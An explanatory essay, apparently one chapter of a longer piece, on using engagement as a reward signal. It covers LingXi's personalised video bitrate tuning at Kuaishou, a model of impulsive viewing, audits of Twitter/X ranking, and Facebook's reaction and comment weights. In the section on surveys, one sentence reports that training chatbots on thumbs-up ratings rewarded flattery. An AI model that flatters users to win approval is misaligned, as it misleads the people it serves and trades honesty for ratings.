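- Differences in picture quality changed the exit rate by about 0.001.
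- Switches between quality levels changed it by nearly 0.01, and switching up was almost as bad as switching down.
- Stalls changed it by about 0.1, and by up to 0.3 in the worst cases.

The exit rate misses viewers who dislike a blurred picture but keep watching, so it doesn't show that stalls matter a hundred times as much as picture quality. The logs also don't come from an experiment, so people who got poor pictures may have differed from the others in ways that affect when they leave.

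The effect of a stall depended on the circumstances, which a fixed penalty per second of stalling can't account for. People who had already watched for more than 20 seconds were more tolerant, people watching in full HD were less tolerant, and several stalls drove away many more viewers than one did.

People also differed widely in their tolerance for stalls, as the rating studies also found. About a fifth of users had almost no tolerance, another fifth put up with more than 5 seconds, and about a tenth kept watching through more than 10. Most people's tolerance stayed much the same from one day to the next.

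### A search for each viewer

Jia and colleagues built a system called LingXi that adjusts an ABR algorithm's settings to make each viewer less likely to leave. It uses a neural network to predict whether the viewer will leave after a stall. The network's inputs are the bitrate and connection speed for the last eight pieces of video, the length and spacing of the viewer's recent stalls, and how long ago a stall last made them quit.

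LingXi personalises only the response to stalls. For picture quality and smoothness, it uses averages over all users, because most exits have nothing to do with either. When the researchers trained the network to predict every exit, only about a fifth of the exits it predicted happened. When they trained it only on data from stalls, it scored above 95% on every measure of accuracy.

LingXi tests a setting by simulating playback. It draws connection speeds from a distribution based on the viewer's recent downloads, lets the ABR algorithm choose bitrates, and after each piece has the virtual viewer leave with the predicted probability. If 400 simulated pieces produce 8 exits under one setting and 12 under another, the exit rates are 2% and 3%, so LingXi ranks the first setting higher.

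Bayesian optimisation then chooses the next setting to try, as in ABRL, but LingXi runs a separate search for each viewer. The search starts only after a viewer has had some stalls, and runs in the background at most once or twice a day.

### Simulated viewers and real ones

The first tests used simulated viewers who quit when their stalls reached a certain number or total length. Jia and colleagues varied both limits to get 64 kinds of viewer. In RobustMPC, a version of the MPC planner, they tried stall penalties from 1 to 20 and penalties for quality changes from 0 to 4. With fixed weights, viewers finished 7.3% to 7.6% of videos on average, depending on the weights. When LingXi set the weights for each viewer, the figure rose to 10.9%. With Pensieve, the figures were 7.2% to 8% for fixed weights and 11.3% when LingXi set them.

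These results give only limited support for personalising the weights rather than looking for the best shared ones. The simulated viewers followed rules that the researchers wrote, and only stalls made them leave. LingXi also changed its weights over time, while the shared weights were fixed. Some of its advantage may therefore come from adapting to the connection, which a shared rule could also do.

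In a second simulation, the researchers fitted an exit model to each of 100 heavy users and used these models as the simulated viewers. LingXi's advantage grew, but the viewers whose behavior it was predicting were now exit predictors too.

The live test lasted ten days and covered 8% of Kuaishou's traffic, with LingXi switched on for the last five. It used HYB, an ABR algorithm with no quality formula. HYB picks the highest bitrate whose predicted download time is less than β times the buffer. In the earlier example, with a 6-second buffer and a 3-megabit-per-second connection, a β of 0.9 allows downloads of up to 5.4 seconds, so HYB picks 3 megabits per second. A β of 0.5 allows only 3 seconds, so HYB picks 1.5 megabits per second. LingXi adjusted β, generally setting it lower for people who often left after stalls.

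| Measure | Change with LingXi |
| --- | --- |
| Total watch time | +0.15% |
| Average bitrate | +0.10% |
| Total stall time | −1.3% |
| Stall time on connections below 2 megabits per second | about −15% |

For someone who watches two hours a day, 0.15% is about 11 seconds. Across the 30 million people in the test, it equals the viewing of 45,000 extra users. The benefit went mainly to people with slow connections, whose video stalls the most.

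The live test shows that adjusting β helped, but not that personal weights improve the linear formula, since HYB doesn't use that formula. LingXi also gave higher values of β to people with faster connections, so the test doesn't show how much of the benefit came from learning people's tastes and how much came from adapting to their networks.

### Watching more than one would choose

Jia and colleagues use watch time as their main measure of experience. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains why this can go wrong even for a company that only wants to make its users happy. It compares the company to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl. If the guest had emptied a bowl of salad, the host could more safely guess that they wanted more.

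In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and the reflective side's preferences count as what the user really wants. The user watches a series of items. Each item is worth v on average to the reflective side and takes up time that would otherwise be worth W. After each item, there is a probability q that the reflective side still wants more. There is also a probability p that the item hooks the impulsive side, which then goes on to the next one regardless. The averages are

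session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the items the user wanted to watch, and the second covers the items watched on impulse afterward. If the net benefit would be negative, the reflective side doesn't open the app.

Let v be 1.5 and W be 1:

| Content | q | p | Items per session | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
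| Starting point | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Stays interesting for longer | 0.929 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

A company that sees only session lengths can't tell the second row from the third. If it keeps making the content harder to stop watching, sessions grow to 15 items, where the user gains nothing, and then drop to zero when the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only p changes, the value that maximises session length always leaves the user with no net benefit.

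Some temptation can be good for users if tempting items are also more enjoyable. Suppose v rises with p as v = 1.5 + 0.4p. The net benefit then peaks at 6 when p = 0.5 and sessions last 11 items. The longest sessions last nearly 19 items, but by then the net benefit is back to zero. Engagement is therefore a good guide to benefit only until sessions reach 11 items.

In the model, the reflective side decides whether to open the app, which is a reason to track how often people come back. If sessions get longer while fewer people visit, the content is probably getting harder to stop watching rather than better. This check works less well if habit also brings people back, and the model omits how addiction changes what people want later. The model also assumes that the reflective side is right, though someone who regrets an evening of silly videos may still have needed the rest.

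Kleinberg and colleagues also consider breaks in a feed, which give the reflective side a chance to leave. If many people leave at a break, the content is probably hard to stop watching. A stall is an unplanned break, and some people who leave during one may be glad they did, but LingXi counts every exit as a failure. Less stalling is probably still good for Kuaishou's users, because frozen video is unpleasant, but the extra 11 seconds of watching isn't evidence of that by itself.

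### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap on Twitter, now called X, between what people do and what they say they want. Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. The company's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with this ranking than with a chronological feed.

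In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets shuffled together and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

Overall, readers liked the algorithm's choices slightly more than the newest tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations. Among political tweets, they liked the algorithm's choices less, by 0.18 standard deviations. The political tweets it picked also expressed much more anger (0.75 standard deviations). Its selection as a whole was more hostile towards the reader's political opponents and left readers with a worse opinion of them.

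Both differences in preference are small. By users' account, ranking by engagement was no worse than chronological order overall, and its failure on political tweets would not show up in an average over all tweets. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and some may have said they wanted the kind of tweets they thought they should want.

Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by that person's answers and kept the top ten. The new feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. People might have accepted polite tweets from the other side, but a pool of 20 may not have contained many.

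A later study of X suggests that some kinds of engagement reflect people's values much better than others. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users about their values and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts, such as caring or tradition. Posts from accounts that users followed tended to match the users' values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that the algorithm promoted from among those posts correlated slightly negatively with the users' values, at −0.15.

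Likes and reposts also matched people's values, but replies hardly did, and among Democrats the correlation between replies and values was slightly negative. People often reply to posts they object to, and X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so arguing with a post may lead the algorithm to show them more posts like it. Epstein and colleagues haven't tested this explanation with an experiment. In their replication, the algorithm's choices again conflicted with Democrats' values but matched Republicans' values very slightly.

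### Facebook's points for comments and anger

A reward based on engagement still needs hand-set weights, because someone has to decide how many likes a reply is worth. Facebook's choices are unusually well documented because Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed internal papers in 2021.

*Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that from 2017 Facebook's ranking algorithm counted each emoji reaction ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" or "angry") as five likes. Posts that drew many reactions tended to keep people engaged, and a reaction took slightly more effort than a like. Facebook hadn't set out to reward anger, and Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects to the headline because "love" earned the same five points as "angry".

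In late 2017, comments, likes and reshares were falling, and Facebook designed a new score called "meaningful social interactions". *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) announced that the feed would favour posts that start conversations. According to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, the staff had little more than a month to choose the weights. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also used experiments to estimate how many more posts people would write if they received extra likes or comments.

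Facebook gave 1 point for a like, 5 for a reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a comment of at least about five words. It could then multiply the points by 0.5 if the two people were only members of the same group, or by 0.3 if they were strangers.

Although these weights had more research behind them than Pensieve's stall penalty, the research measured how many posts people went on to write. That number matters to Facebook, but it isn't the same as how meaningful an interaction was. The score also didn't depend on what a comment said, so a post with four long, angry comments from friends earned 120 points, more than the 100 points for a post with 100 likes.

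The change worked by Facebook's own measures. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that in tests in August 2018, the change slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of daily users. But many of the users Facebook surveyed that summer said their feeds had got worse.

Publishers and politicians also changed what they posted. One Polish party told Facebook that its share of negative posts had risen from half to 80% because of the new ranking. Parties have a motive to blame the algorithm, but Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints in Spain, Taiwan and India. A change in the weights can alter what people write as well as the order in which others see it. The audit of Twitter couldn't detect changes in what people wrote because it compared two feeds at a single moment.

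Over the next few years, Facebook repeatedly cut the value of an angry reaction:

| Date | "Angry", in likes | "Love", in likes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

In 2019, Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation and toxic posts. Proposals to lower the reaction's weight failed that year, partly because managers hesitated to value one emotion above another. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, once suggested that people use "angry" to show that they dislike something. For users who did so, the weight should have been negative, but it was positive, so the formula showed them more of what they disliked.

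Angry reactions made up a very small part of the total score. According to a 2020 document, users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, compared with 11 billion for "love" and 63 billion for "like". Even at five points each, "angry" would have supplied less than 2% of the points from these three buttons. But angry reactions were concentrated on particular posts and could move them a long way up the feed.

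After Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and were as active as before. Facebook adjusted other weights around the same time, so this change may not explain all of the improvement. When comparing 0 with 0.5, staff also considered which would be easier to defend in public, according to a July 2020 document that Metz quotes.

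Other parts of the formula had simpler faults. Until late 2020, a comment containing only a full stop was worth 15 likes, and people posted such comments to push posts up the feed. Scores also had no upper limit. Facebook demoted harmful posts by halving their scores, which worked for a typical post with a few hundred points. But a few posts had scores as high as a billion and stayed at the top even after being halved.

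Facebook also judged proposed fixes by their effect on the score. Its formula boosted posts that were likely to be reshared in long chains. In spring 2020, Facebook removed this boost for political and health information, which reduced the spread of false content. Hagey and Horwitz report that when staff proposed going further, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but not to launch it if it materially reduced "meaningful social interactions".

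### Learning from satisfaction surveys

A company can ask a sample of users about individual posts or videos and train a model to predict their answers, instead of guessing how many likes a comment is worth. It can then include the predictions in the ranking formula for all users. The model is a learned reward for single items, trained on answers from real users rather than a panel.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, surveys people who watch Reels, its short videos. PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026) reports that the survey asks a random sample of viewers to rate how well a video matches their interests on a five-point scale. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) says the resulting model recommended more high-quality niche videos and raised engagement, retention and satisfaction.

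News reports disagree about how much Meta's Reels algorithm improved at identifying what interests people. *Meta’s New Reels Algorithm Prioritises “True Interest” Over Engagement* (Lakhani, 2026) reports a rise in precision from 48.3% to 63.2%, while Social Media Today reports a rise from 48.3% to more than 70%. People can still regret staying up to watch a video that matches their interests perfectly, so a question about regret might give different answers.

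Other companies have had similar results. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts on seven large platforms agreed that many platforms already use predicted survey answers in their rankings, and that doing so can increase retention. In these cases, ranking for user satisfaction also kept users coming back. The gains may be smaller where a survey would favour content that people value but that brings them back less often, and a company funded by advertising has little reason to use survey answers in that case.

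The main practical problem with surveys is that, as Kleinberg and colleagues note, they produce orders of magnitude fewer observations than engagement does. The researchers suggest using survey answers to check engagement instead of replacing it. If changes that lengthen sessions also raise satisfaction, the company can keep using session length, but it should rely on session length less if satisfaction falls. The company can also compare how long people want to spend on the app with how long they do. Eliminating that gap would be a poor goal, though, since people who never open the app have no gap.

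Survey answers can also mislead. The people who answer may differ from those who don't, and an answer given right after a video may reflect the same impulse that kept the person watching. OpenAI had a related problem when it trained chatbots on thumbs-up ratings, which rewarded flattery.

### The case for engagement data

Most rankings still rely mainly on engagement, for good reasons. Engagement data is plentiful because every session adds to it. Collecting it doesn't interrupt anyone, whereas asking for ratings spoils the viewing, which is why Jia and colleagues avoided them. It also records choices for which people gave something up, if only time. Many economists trust such choices more than what people say, which may not predict what they do.

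Rankings based on engagement also keep users. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) reports that in experiments, people with engagement-ranked feeds consistently come back more in the long run than people with chronological ones. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) describes an internal Facebook presentation, according to which use drops immediately wherever the company turns ranking off. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the user's reflective side decides whether to come back, so long-run retention is better evidence of value than long sessions are. However, the retention evidence only compares engagement ranking with chronological order, which is a low standard.

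A designer also can't easily skew engagement measures toward a preferred result. The engineers at Kuaishou could have declared the variant with fewer stalls the winner because it scored highest on the standard formula. But watch time didn't support that choice, and they couldn't change how long people had watched by adjusting a weight.

Single outcomes, such as total watch time or the number of people who return, have this advantage. It mostly disappears when a company combines likes, comments and reshares into one score, because the designer then chooses how much each one counts. Facebook could make a comment worth 30 likes or an angry reaction worth nothing, and publishers could write posts to attract the reactions that counted most.

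Watch time is also a safer measure for some decisions than for others. An adaptive bitrate (ABR) algorithm controls only how a video is delivered, so it has few ways to keep people watching other than sharpening the picture and reducing stalls. A recommender system chooses which videos to show, so it can also increase watch time by finding ones that people can't stop watching.
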